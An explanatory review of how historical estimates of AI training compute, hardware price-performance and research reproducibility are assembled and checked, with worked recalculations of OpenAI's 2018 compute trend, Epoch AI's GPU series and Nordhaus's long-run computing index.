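# Sources and reproducibility of historical estimates of AI compute and performance

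## What a historical trend estimate consists of and how it can be checked

Histories of AI compute and performance record how the speed of computers, the amount of computation used to train AI systems, and the results those systems achieve have changed over time. Some cover a few years and others go back to the 1950s. Researchers mostly assembled them afterwards from papers, price lists, charts and press reports, rather than from measurements taken for the purpose, and filled the gaps with assumptions. The result is usually a single growth rate, which people tend to quote without the assumptions.

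Forecasters and governments rely heavily on these rates. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), mandated by governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, bases its outlook to 2030 on training compute growing about fivefold a year and methods becoming two to six times more efficient each year. Its summary gives the growth in compute by 2030 as 125-fold, while its main text gives roughly 3,000-fold. The two figures appear to compound the same fivefold rate over three years and five years respectively (5^3 is 125, 5^5 is 3,125). Regulation also depends on these estimates. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. If developers need less computation every year to reach the same performance, increasingly capable models will fall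 below that threshold, and regulators need historical estimates to judge how quickly this will happen.

### The quantities

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of FLOP a machine performs per second. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, that is, to adjust its internal numbers until it fits its data. Some sources measure training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second sustained for a day, or 8.64 x 10^19 FLOP.

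Developers often don't publish training compute, so others have to estimate it. One way is to count the operations that the model's design requires for each training example and multiply by the number of examples. Another is to multiply the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, the length of the run, and utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the run achieves. Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. A hundred chips with a peak of 10^14 FLOP/s, running for ten days at 40% utilisation, do about 3.5 x 10^21 FLOP, or 40 petaflop/s-days. Assuming 20% utilisation instead would halve the estimate.

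The doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double. A doubling time of d months means growth by a factor of 2^(12/d) a year, so doubling times that seem similar can imply very different growth. OpenAI's 2018 estimate for training compute, 3.4 months, is equivalent to growth of about 11.5 times a year. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) found a doubling time of 5.7 months for all but the unusually large systems between 2010 and 2022, or about 4.3 times a year. Over five years, these rates give roughly 200,000-fold and 1,500-fold growth.

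A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss (a measure of its prediction error) from its size, its training data or its compute. Bengio and colleagues caution that these laws are patterns observed in past models and may fail at scales nobody has tried. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a method from 2020 needs 100 units of compute to reach some score and a method from 2022 needs 25, the requirement has halved every year. Researchers rarely have both numbers, because few people train an old method at a new scale. They often infer the missing number from a scaling law, so any error in the law carries over into the estimate of progress.

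### Four layers, and what goes wrong in each

A trend estimate consists of a list of systems, a number for each system, the conversions that make the numbers comparable, and a line fitted to the results. Sevilla and colleagues listed 123 "milestone" systems, assigned each a figure for training compute, expressed the figures in FLOP, and fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute against publication date. Steady exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the line's slope gives the doubling time.

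An invented series shows how much each layer matters.

| Year | Training compute (units of 10^18 FLOP) | Doublings since 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1 | 0 |
| 2013 | 2 | 1 |
| 2014 | 32 | 5 |
| 2015 | 128 | 7 |
| 2016 | 128 | 7 |

The ordinary least-squares line through the last column rises by 2.0 doublings a year, so compute doubles every six months, or grows fourfold a year.

Now suppose the compiler overlooked a larger system from 2016 that took 1,024 units. Replacing the 128-unit entry with that system shortens the doubling time to 4.6 months. None of the five original numbers was wrong, so the difference comes entirely from which systems are on the list.

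Suppose instead that the list is fine but the 2016 run used a quarter of the chips the compiler assumed, so its entry should be 32. The doubling time becomes 7.5 months. The same fourfold error in the 2014 entry would not change the doubling time, because a point in the middle of the series shifts the fitted line up or down without changing its slope. Errors at the ends do change the slope, and the evidence is often poorest there, because old systems are thinly documented and the developers of new ones disclose little.

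Conversions are easier to overlook. Many chips do a multiplication and an addition in one step, which some people count as one operation and others as two. If the developers of the 2012 and 2013 systems counted pairs and the later developers counted single operations, the two early entries need doubling, and the doubling time rises to 7.1 months. If all five developers had counted pairs, every entry would double and the doubling time would stay at six months. A conversion error changes the trend only if the error changes over time. For example, if real utilisation was improving, using the same guess at utilisation for every system overstates the compute of early systems relative to later ones and so understates growth.

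Even when every number is right, the trend depends on which years are fitted. Fitting only 2012 to 2014 gives a doubling time of 4.8 months, while fitting only 2014 to 2016 gives twelve months. Analysts can read this difference as a slowdown or as noise around a steady trend, and five data points are too few to tell which reading is right.

The same happens with real data. For 2016 to 2022, Sevilla and colleagues got a doubling time of 6.7 months from all 79 systems, 5.9 months without 19 unusually large ones, and 10.7 months from those 19 alone, with an interval from 7.9 to 25.6 months. They acknowledge that they picked the large group by intuition and justified the choice afterwards with a statistical threshold. Their doubling time for the period before 2010 varies less, with roughly 20 months in the abstract, 21.3 in the results and 18 in the conclusion. They published the dataset, so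 readers can fit the trends again.

### Recount, reanalysis, rerun

Of the three ways to check a historical trend estimate, reanalysis takes the least work. It means fitting a new statistical model to data that someone else has published, so it requires only the table of numbers. It tests whether the fitted trend holds with a different starting year, a different formula, or a few outliers removed. In the invented series, a reanalyst would quickly notice that the two halves do not match, but would not discover that two developers had counted operations differently, because the table contains only the final numbers and not how they were produced.

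A recount estimates the quantity again from the original sources. It can reveal misread units, arithmetic mistakes, systems that the first compiler missed, and assumptions that a second person would not have made. But recounts can agree and still be wrong if they rely on the same evidence. If a paper gives the length of a training run as eight days when it took eighteen, every recount that uses that figure will be wrong by the same factor. Similarly, two estimators may share an error if both assume 40% utilisation because it is the usual assumption. Agreement between recounts is most informative when they start from different evidence, such as the hardware in one case and the model's design in the other.

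Even recent papers often require recounting. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) needed a compute estimate for one experiment from each of 100 papers presented in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They could take the figure directly from the paper in only 20 cases and had to estimate the other 80.

A rerun means executing an old program, or repeating an old training run, and measuring it again. Chess players have rerun old engines on new computers. Because a rerun produces new evidence, it can show that a reported score was wrong. Unlike reading, it also lets an experimenter change the hardware while holding the program fixed, or the reverse. It can't show whether the system belonged on the list or whether the trend line was sensible.

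A rerun can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) reports that the Association for Computing Machinery calls a result reproducible if an independent team can obtain it with the original authors' code and data. But the code may not do what its accompanying paper describes. *Position* mentions models trained on the test data and researchers who kept the best of several training attempts. Rerunning a program that trains on its own test set reproduces the inflated score. In other cases, the published code omits a step, such as averaging the predictions of several models, so the rerun produces a lower score and it is hard to say why.

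Mismatches of this sort are common. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an AI system to compare 100 papers from that conference with their code. The system flagged 609 discrepancies among the 87 papers that had released code. It could find the code behind every result it traced in only 8% of the papers. Eleven researchers checked 120 of the findings and judged 1.7% of them incorrect, so false alarms explain little of the total.

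### How often reproduction succeeds

A stricter check is to rebuild the method from its written description without using the original code. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) reports attempts to do this for 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017. Raff counted a paper as reproduced if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims, and he allowed some latitude, so a claimed 700-fold speedup passed if he saw 300-fold. He reproduced 162 papers, or 63.5%. The year of publication made no detectable difference, which is mildly reassuring for anyone working with old results. Replies from authors were strongly associated with success. Of the 50 papers whose authors he contacted, Raff reproduced 22 of the 26 that got a reply and 1 of the 24 that did not, though he allows that a reply may also have spurred him to try harder. These results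 come from one person, who chose papers that interested him, many of them for a software library he was writing.

Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, think 63.5% is probably too high for that reason. They started with 30 highly cited papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016, dropped eight that needed data or hardware they couldn't get, and spent at most 40 hours trying to reproduce each of the rest. They fully or partly reproduced half of the 22, including 6 of the 7 whose original researchers had shared code and data and 5 of the 15 with only shared data. The sample is tiny and "partly" is generous (one matching experiment was enough), but a gap that wide is hard to attribute to chance alone. The result doesn't contradict Raff's finding of no link between code release and success, because he never looked at the code.

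AI agents now do some of this work. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, opened a challenge to reproduce papers from another large conference claim by claim, and participants claimed all 750 of its grants of computing time. In the trial by Salunkhe and colleagues, the best of four agents reproduced the chosen result for 41% of papers when code, data and trained weights were available, and for 27% when it had to train the model itself. Without code, the best rate was 15%. None of the four was the strongest model then available, so these rates are better treated as a lower bound. The availability of code may eventually matter more than the ability of the agents, and Hicsonmez and colleagues found that the share of accepted papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five conferences they tracked.

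For histories of compute, the most telling reproduction results concern the size of the experiments. Raff had access to a computing cluster but never reproduced a paper that needed one. Salunkhe and colleagues capped their experiments at 96 hours on a single H100, a standard data-centre chip. That much computing costs under $200 at their price. In the group allowed the full 96 hours, one attempt in 48 succeeded, and the agents used only 6.2% of their time, so lack of money didn't stop them. The frontier training runs at the top of a modern compute trend cost about $500 million each, by the estimate that Bengio and colleagues cite. Nobody outside the developer is going to rerun one of those to check a data point, so the remaining ways to check it are recounts and reanalyses.

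## Hardware speed and price series

Histories of computer hardware track either the speed of machines or their price-performance, which is the speed a buyer gets for a given sum. Price-performance is usually expressed in FLOP/s per inflation-adjusted dollar. When it improves, a developer can train a larger model on the same budget, so forecasts of AI progress often start from its historical growth rate. Published doubling times for price-performance range from about one year to about five, largely because researchers used different machines, prices and speeds.

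### From hand calculation to microprocessors

The roboticist Hans Moravec compiled an influential table of historical machines for his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He rated each machine by how much information it could process per second. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, gives the formula as

power = (6 + log2(memory) + word length / 2) / ((7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8)

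The denominator is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. The numerator measures the information in each operation, and word length is the number of bits the machine handles at once. The formula's main attraction is that these inputs are available for almost every computer since 1940. But memory enters only through its logarithm, so doubling the memory of a 32-bit machine from 2^20 units raises the rating by 2.4%. Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation proposed a rival formula in 1966 that multiplies by memory, so the same change would double the rating. Knight's formula also counts the time a machine spends moving data in and out.

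Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, combined these and other measures into one index covering 253 devices up to 2006, in which a person calculating by hand scores one. He measured early machines by their speed of addition and recent ones by benchmarks, which time a computer on a fixed set of tasks. His sources were US Army surveys for 1945 to 1961, Knight's studies up to 1966, and a web compilation by John McCallum up to 2003. He evaluated the later machines himself.

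The evidence from before 1945 is much thinner. Nordhaus found data on 32 technologies from before 1940 and considered 12 of them reasonably reliable. Estimates for the same early machine differed by up to a factor of three. This uncertainty hardly affects his headline result, a two-trillion-fold gain in speed since 1850, because a threefold error at the start changes the annual growth rate by only 0.7 percentage points. It matters more for the claim that computing improved slowly before the Second World War, because he estimated growth of only about 3% a year for that period.

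His growth rates are easy to misread because nearly all of them are logarithmic. He reports that the cost of a computation fell by 37% a year from 1945 to 1980 and by 64% a year afterwards. On his scale, 64% means that a dollar bought 90% more computing each year (e^0.64 is 1.90), so computing per dollar doubled every 13 months. At the earlier rate, it doubled about every 22 months. The 87% annual growth he gives for the fastest supercomputers is instead an ordinary percentage, and the speeds he quotes imply 63% on the logarithmic scale.

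Nordhaus also checked whether joining so many measures had distorted the index. A colleague timed a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a 1.7 GHz Dell computer. Moravec's formula then gave a performance of 470 billion times hand calculation, compared with 410 billion in the index. This close agreement across eleven orders of magnitude is good evidence against a large drift, at least for arithmetic. Nordhaus's online spreadsheet has 14 pages of data and calculations that can be used for further checks.

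### Series that share their data

The research project AI Impacts compared several long-run series in 2015. Its figures convert to doubling times as follows.

| Series | Measure of speed | Time for a tenfold gain per dollar | Doubling time | Main source of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, 2001 version | Standard operations | 5 years | 1.5 years | Moravec |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber, 2014 | Instructions | 5 years | 1.5 years | Koh and Magee, who drew largely on Moravec |
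| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Instructions | 5.6 years | 1.7 years | McCallum |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | FLOP/s on a benchmark | 7.7 years | 2.3 years | McCallum |
| Wikipedia | Theoretical FLOP/s | 4 years | 1.2 years | Often uncited |

The first two rows agree, but they share most of their data. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) notes that many people had reused Moravec's table and that it still needed checking. The 2007 version of the Nordhaus study is not a fully independent check, because it relies on McCallum for many machines and so overlaps with Sandberg and Bostrom instead. AI Impacts also noticed that the vertical axis of a chart in the 2001 version appeared to be wrong by about seven orders of magnitude. A mislabelled axis would not affect the growth rate, but it would badly mislead anyone who read a price off the chart.

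Wikipedia's table gives the cost of the cheapest hardware that could in theory reach one GFLOPS, or 10^9 FLOP/s. AI Impacts called the table "dubious". Its 2015 entry was more than ten times cheaper than any price AI Impacts could find, and AI Impacts found no support for it in half an hour of searching. The table had only two entries from before 1990, while Sandberg and Bostrom had hundreds, so AI Impacts preferred their slower rate of price decline.

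AI Impacts found much slower progress for more recent years, with a tenfold gain taking 10 to 16 years on data from about 2011 to 2017. Grace (2017), writing for the project, suspected that poor conversion between measures explained part of the disagreement with older records, and acknowledged that the investigation might contain other errors.

### Price-performance of GPUs

Most AI systems run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. A GPU's speed depends heavily on the number format, because it processes shorter numbers faster. A 16-bit number takes half the space of a 32-bit number and is less precise, but neural networks usually work despite the lower precision.

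In AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), the rate of price decline depends heavily on the number format. A tenfold fall in price per FLOPS would take 17 years at 32 bits and ten years at 16 bits, or five years at 16 bits when counting fused multiply-add, which combines multiplication and addition in one step. The corresponding doubling times for FLOPS per dollar are 5.1, 3.0 and 1.5 years.

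Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022), in *Trends in GPU price-performance*, got a very different result at 32 bits, with price-performance doubling every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72). Working for Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, they merged two existing lists and removed duplicates, which left 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Their 16-bit trend, from the 91 GPUs with usable figures, was about the same. They attributed the faster fused multiply-add result from AI Impacts to its method, which tracked the best price available at each date and left only nine data points.

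Some of their data-cleaning decisions are debatable. They dropped everything before 2006, partly because they couldn't confirm the speeds in data sheets and partly because the data "just looks fishy in the graph". They also discarded the 16-bit speeds of 20 GPUs as suspected errors because they were about 60 times lower than the 32-bit speeds. Those figures may well have been right, since NVIDIA's GeForce 10 consumer cards run 16-bit arithmetic at one sixty-fourth of their 32-bit speed. Discarding them doesn't affect the main 32-bit trend.

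Outsiders can't easily test these decisions, because Hobbhahn and Besiroglu published their code but said they were unable to publish the data. They had found mistakes in one of the two source lists, and the Median Group, which compiled it, corrected them. Epoch AI now offers a free, openly licensed download of specifications and prices for more than 170 AI chips. This list is smaller and covers only AI hardware, but anyone can use it to refit the trends.

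### Choices that move the trend

In the 2022 study, the estimated rate of improvement depended on which GPUs were included. The price-performance of the best GPU in each month doubled every 2.95 years, more slowly than for the full set. For the 26 GPUs that researchers had used for notable AI models, it doubled every 2.07 years, faster than for the full set, though the interval runs from 1.54 to 3.13 years. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu suspected that AI laboratories had moved towards better GPUs over time. If so, the 2.07-year figure partly reflects changes in what laboratories bought.

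A newer series from Epoch AI is designed to measure purchases. It covers 24 AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025 and divides the total performance sold in each quarter by the total spent. This average performance per dollar grows by 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI published the quarterly figures, and fitting a line to the averages they imply reproduces the 49%. But the first and last quarters alone imply only 40%, because performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then rose steeply as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. The series is a weak basis for a long-run rate because it covers only twelve quarters and includes one big change of chip generation.

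Prices are harder to establish than speeds. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), a popular chart built on Epoch AI's data, uses launch prices, so a chip's price-performance never improves after release, even if sellers discount it. In Epoch AI's sales series, by contrast, the price of NVIDIA's H100 falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. After adjusting for inflation, the H100 delivers 25% more performance per dollar at the end of the series than at the beginning. Most other chips in the series keep a single estimated price. For Google's and Amazon's chips, Epoch AI uses what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, which makes the chips look cheaper than they would be to an outside buyer.

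Estimates also depend on how much of the computer the price covers. Nordhaus cites a $218 processor inside an $809 Dell. In his series, the price of computing power fell 51% a year from 1969 to 2005, while the official US index for computers and peripherals fell 19% a year over almost the same period. He attributes part of the gap to drives, software and other parts whose prices fell more slowly. Recent GPU series usually include only the price of the chip or card and exclude electricity, whereas Nordhaus included operating costs.

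Adjusting for inflation makes little difference over three years. Without the adjustment, the 49% in Epoch AI's sales series becomes 45%. The choice of adjustment matters much more over 156 years. Nordhaus finds that computation became seven trillion times cheaper relative to general prices and 73 trillion times cheaper relative to wages.

Most GPU series use peak speed, which manufacturers calculate from a chip's design, rather than measured speed, because peak speed is available for every chip. The gap between the two is the utilisation problem that also affects estimates of training compute. Measured speed, however, depends on the benchmark. Nordhaus compared two benchmarks on the same 30 personal computers and found improvement of 38% a year on one and 24% on the other, and the publishers couldn't explain why. For modern AI systems, measured speed also depends on how many requests the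 system is serving. *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) describes results from November 2026 in which an NVIDIA system produced about 48,900 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second when serving 1,536 requests at once. With five requests it produced about 800 per second, but each user got an answer five times faster.

### Two GPUs compared

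NVIDIA's data sheets for two data-centre GPUs, the P100 (2016) and the H100 (2022), show how number format affects speed. Speeds are peak values in trillions of operations per second, for the versions that plug into NVIDIA's own server boards.

| Basis | P100 | H100 | Ratio | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 10.6 | 67 | 6.3 | 36% | 2.3 years |
| Fastest format | 21.2 (16-bit) | 1,979 (8-bit) | 93 | 113% | 11 months |
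| Fastest format, multiplied by its bit width | 339 | 15,832 | 47 | 90% | 13 months |

The annual growth factor is the sixth root of the ratio, since the chips are six years apart. Most of the difference between the first two rows comes from the H100's circuits for multiplying small blocks of numbers at low precision, which the P100 lacks. The third row uses the measure in Epoch AI's sales series, which counts an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one. NVIDIA's sheet also lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations, but this assumes that half the numbers in certain positions are zero, so the chip can skip them. Using that figure would shorten the doubling time in the second row to under ten months.

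The 2022 study rejected "Huang's law", the claim by NVIDIA's chief executive that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, as strongly overstated. That rate is a doubling time of 13 months, the same as in the third row. The claim therefore holds for this pair of GPUs when the comparison includes new number formats, but not for 32-bit arithmetic on typical GPUs. The faster rates are probably closer to what AI developers experienced, since moving from 32-bit training on a P100 to 16-bit training on an H100 raised peak speed 93-fold. But developers can't keep halving the number of bits indefinitely, and some chips already use four.

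Neither rate accounts for price. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that 32-bit speed doubled every 1.67 years and 16-bit speed every 1.43 years, while release prices doubled about every five years. Subtracting price growth from speed growth gives a price-performance doubling time of about 2.5 years at 32 bits, very close to the 2022 estimate, and 2.0 years at 16 bits.

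### Memory and communication

FLOP/s measures only how fast a chip can do arithmetic. When running a trained model (inference), the chip must also read the model's parameters from memory for each new token, along with stored results from the earlier text. AI agents add to the demand on memory because they work through many steps and build up long records. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) explains that a chip can run short of memory capacity while its arithmetic units and memory connection are both partly idle. Large models also run across several chips, which have to exchange data.

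*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which combines FLOP/s with memory and communication between chips. The approach is somewhat similar to Knight's 1966 formula. Nexithon Technologies reports that NVIDIA's GB300 has about 25 times the H100's capacity for agentic work by this index, but only 2.5 times its 8-bit speed. Part of the gain comes from the connections between chips. GB300 chips in linked groups of 72 have about 1.9 times the capacity per chip of closely related B300 chips in groups of eight. A series based on the processor's FLOP/s cannot show this difference.

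Li (2026) combined the index with chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that total capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Both totals include growth in the number of chips. The ratio between them is a 1.8-fold gain in inference capacity per unit of 8-bit computing capacity, which a FLOP/s series would not show.

The older series can also overstate progress. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that FLOP/s doubled every 2.3 years, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, doubled every 4.1 years. Over eight years those rates give 11-fold and 4-fold growth, so FLOP/s overstated the improvement almost threefold for work that depended on memory bandwidth. The error seems to have changed direction as manufacturers linked more chips together, so no constant correction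 can fix the old figures. They are still usable as records of peak arithmetic, and are more informative about training, where arithmetic is more often the limit, than about serving agents.

The index also has limits, because its figures come from a model of how chips handle agentic work. Those figures could be tested against benchmarks such as AgentX, which the chip research firm SemiAnalysis released in August 2026 to time agentic work on real hardware. Extending the index far into the past would be harder, because a P100 has 16 gigabytes of memory and many current models need hundreds. Nordhaus had the same difficulty with computers that could not have run the tasks in later benchmarks, and concluded that an index based on modern tasks would show an even faster fall in price than his own.

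## OpenAI's 2018 training-compute trend and its recounts

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, charted the compute behind 15 well-known AI systems and found that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. The series starts with AlexNet, an image-recognition network from September 2012. Its largest entry is AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that DeepMind published in October 2017, which took more than 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. That is 18.2 doublings in 61 months, so these two systems alone give the same 3.4-month doubling time as the line OpenAI fitted to the whole chart.

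Later recounts have produced doubling times from about five months to more than two years. The results differ mostly because the recounts cover different years and systems. Differences in the estimates for individual systems explain little of the spread.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

OpenAI's preferred method was to count operations. In training, a network first processes an example (the forward pass), and the training program then works back through the layers to find out how each weight should change (the backward pass). Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a 2022 guide based on OpenAI's methods, explains that the backward pass involves two calculations per layer, each about as large as the forward one. One finds how the error depends on the layer's weights and the other how it depends on the layer's input. The total is therefore about three times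 the forward pass:

training compute = operations per forward pass × 3 × examples × epochs

An epoch is one pass through the training data. A forward pass takes about two operations per connection, a multiplication and an addition. A dense language model uses all its parameters for every token and has about as many connections as parameters, so the formula becomes 6 × parameters × tokens. Training a billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. This shortcut fails for image networks that apply the same parameters at many positions, and for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

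The alternative, the hardware estimate, multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and utilisation. OpenAI usually assumed 33% utilisation for GPUs and 17% for CPUs, based on its own experience. Later evidence suggests that 33% was a sensible guess. Hobbhahn measured 30% to 75% for most of the networks he ran on a single P100, and Epoch AI's guide cites figures from 25% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. Not knowing the number format can cause a larger error. MedBERT's developers reported training the medical language model for a week on one V100 GPU but didn't give the format. *Estimation*, the documentation for Epoch AI's model database, notes that the choice of format could change the estimate fourfold.

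OpenAI applied both methods to AlexNet. For the operation count, it took 1.2 million images, 90 epochs and 0.75 billion multiply-add pairs per forward pass. Multiplying by two operations per pair, and by three to cover the forward and backward passes, gives 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP. For the hardware estimate, OpenAI used the training time given in the AlexNet paper, between five and six days on two GTX 580 GPUs. Two chips at 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s, running for 5.5 days at 33% utilisation, do 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP. OpenAI gives the results as 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. Without its intermediate rounding, they are 0.0056 and 0.0057.

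### How accurate OpenAI's entries are

OpenAI aimed for estimates correct within a factor of two to three. It used both methods wherever it could and confirmed most of its estimates with the systems' developers. Its appendix gives both calculations for five systems, and multiplying the printed inputs reveals a few small errors.

| System | Operation count: published | Recomputed | Hardware time: published | Recomputed |
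|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.0054 | 0.0056 | 0.0058 | 0.0057 |
| Seq2Seq | 0.085 | 0.129 | 0.093 | 0.092 |
| VGG | 0.098 | 0.099 | 0.12 | 0.101 |
| DeepSpeech2 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Neural Architecture Search | 22 | 22 | 31 | 31 |

All compute figures are in petaflop/s-days. The largest error is for Seq2Seq, a translation network, where the printed inputs give a result 50% higher than the published one. After recomputing, though, the two methods never differ by more than a factor of 1.4. Their agreement is good support for OpenAI's stated accuracy because they start from different evidence. Epoch AI's guide reports a similar comparison in which the methods differed by at most a factor of 1.7.

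Some other entries are much weaker. For Neural Machine Translation, Google's translation system, OpenAI had hardware details only for a research version, which imply 2.4 petaflop/s-days of training compute. The production version used 100 to 1,000 times more data but passed over it once instead of ten times, so it needed between 10 and 100 times as much compute. OpenAI multiplied by the geometric mean of 10 and 100, about 32, and published 79 petaflop/s-days. The full range is 24 to 242 petaflop/s-days, before allowing for uncertainty about utilisation.

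The appendix also shows no calculations for four of the 15 systems, including AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero, which are among the last entries in the series, where an error would change the slope most. The choice of systems is open to question too. OpenAI said it chose results that "used a lot of compute for their time", yet the chart includes DQN, an Atari-playing program from 2013 that used about 200 times less compute than AlexNet. Such a low point early in the series makes the fitted line steeper.

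Still, errors of the size OpenAI allowed for would not change the doubling time much. If the AlexNet estimate were three times too low and the AlphaGo Zero estimate three times too high, the doubling time between them would be 4.1 months. If both errors were reversed, it would be 2.9 months.

In 2019 OpenAI extended the series back to 1959 and found a doubling time of about two years before 2012. It aimed only for the right order of magnitude in the added estimates, because many old papers omit details of the computers involved. That is accurate enough for a trend spanning half a century, since a tenfold error at one end would change a two-year doubling time by only about three months.

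### Two estimates for the first transformer

The 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need* introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. OpenAI listed the paper among results that needed little compute, at 0.089 petaflop/s-days (7.7 × 10^18 FLOP), but didn't show the calculation. In its documentation, Epoch AI counts the operations and gets 6.97 × 10^18 FLOP, which is 9% lower.

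The close match is partly luck, because Epoch AI's calculation contains an error. The transformer represents each token as a list of 1,024 numbers. Its attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, consist of 16 parallel "heads", and each head condenses the 1,024 numbers into lists of 64. Epoch AI gives the operations per token in such a layer as

2 × H × (W × (2D + N) + L × (D + N) + N × M)

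Here H is the number of heads (16), W is the width of the input, D and N are the sizes of the lists inside each head (both 64), L is the sequence length (20) and M is the width of the output (1,024). The worked example sets W to 64, but it should be 1,024, the width the same example gives for each token a few lines earlier.

| Step | W = 64 | W = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| One attention layer | 2.6 × 10^6 | 8.5 × 10^6 |
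| Six blocks, each with three attention and two fully connected layers | 2.5 × 10^8 | 3.5 × 10^8 |
| Forward pass, including the final layer | 3.1 × 10^8 | 4.2 × 10^8 |
| Training (× 3 × 25,000 tokens × 300,000 steps) | 7.0 × 10^18 | 9.3 × 10^18 |

The corrected total is a third higher than Epoch AI's figure and a fifth higher than OpenAI's. A hardware estimate of 8.5 × 10^18 FLOP falls between OpenAI's figure and the corrected total. It is based on the 3.5 days on eight P100 GPUs reported in the transformer paper, and assumes the P100's 32-bit peak speed and 33% utilisation.

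Epoch AI's example includes a parameter count that should have exposed the wrong width. The count comes to 210 million, close to the paper's 213 million, but with the right width it would be 268 million. The check passed because a second error offset the first. The example counts three separate tables of word vectors, while the transformer uses a single table for all three purposes. Correcting both errors gives 207 million.

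An error of a third is trivial on a chart that spans many orders of magnitude. Readers can find and fix this one because Epoch AI printed every step, whereas they have to trust OpenAI's figure of 0.089. But publishing the steps doesn't guarantee that anyone will check them. The error is in both the 2022 guide and the current documentation. Sevilla and colleagues, who added a note explaining their reasoning to each entry in their dataset, say that few people had suggested corrections.

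### Whether growth stopped in 2018

Lyzhov's *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) argued that the trend had ended at about the time OpenAI described it. Lyzhov added seven newer systems to OpenAI's chart. Compute in the largest runs had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. A run on the old trend line in 2021 would have needed roughly 100 times as much compute as GPT-3, and Lyzhov estimated that it would have cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

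A recount that follows only the largest training runs can depend on a single estimate. Lyzhov estimated that training AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, took 2 × 10^23 FLOP. An earlier calculation had given 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, mainly because it assumed 600 agents rather than Lyzhov's 12. With that higher figure, the trend would have roughly continued. A later correction lowered the estimate to 6 × 10^22 FLOP, on the grounds that Lyzhov had confused Google's TPU chips with the boards that carry them. The three figures span a factor of 40, although all come from the same simple formula.

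Lyzhov was right that growth had slowed, but it hadn't stopped. By Epoch AI's estimates, the largest known run grew from 3 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3 in May 2020 to 5 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini Ultra in December 2023, or about 4.2-fold a year. The Gemini Ultra estimate is fairly uncertain because Google has not published a figure.

### One slowing trend or two mixed trends

Sevilla and colleagues used OpenAI's methods on a much longer list. To be included, a system had to learn from data, have reported experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to be notable, for example by having more than 1,000 citations or historical importance. They chose systems from 2020 onwards subjectively, because these had had little time to gather citations. Like OpenAI, they counted compute only for the final training run, leaving out earlier trial runs.

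They then split their data at the end of OpenAI's period, which gave these doubling times in months.

| Systems | September 2012 to December 2017 | December 2017 to February 2022 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Regular-scale | 4.5 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Large-scale (from September 2015) | 3.0 | 8.7 | 10.7 |

A recount limited to the years OpenAI covered used 31 systems, twice as many as OpenAI, and estimated that training compute doubled every 3.7 months (95% interval 2.8 to 6.2). OpenAI's estimate of 3.4 months is well inside that interval. The slower doubling time of 5.7 months (4.9 to 6.8) appears only when the data run to 2022.

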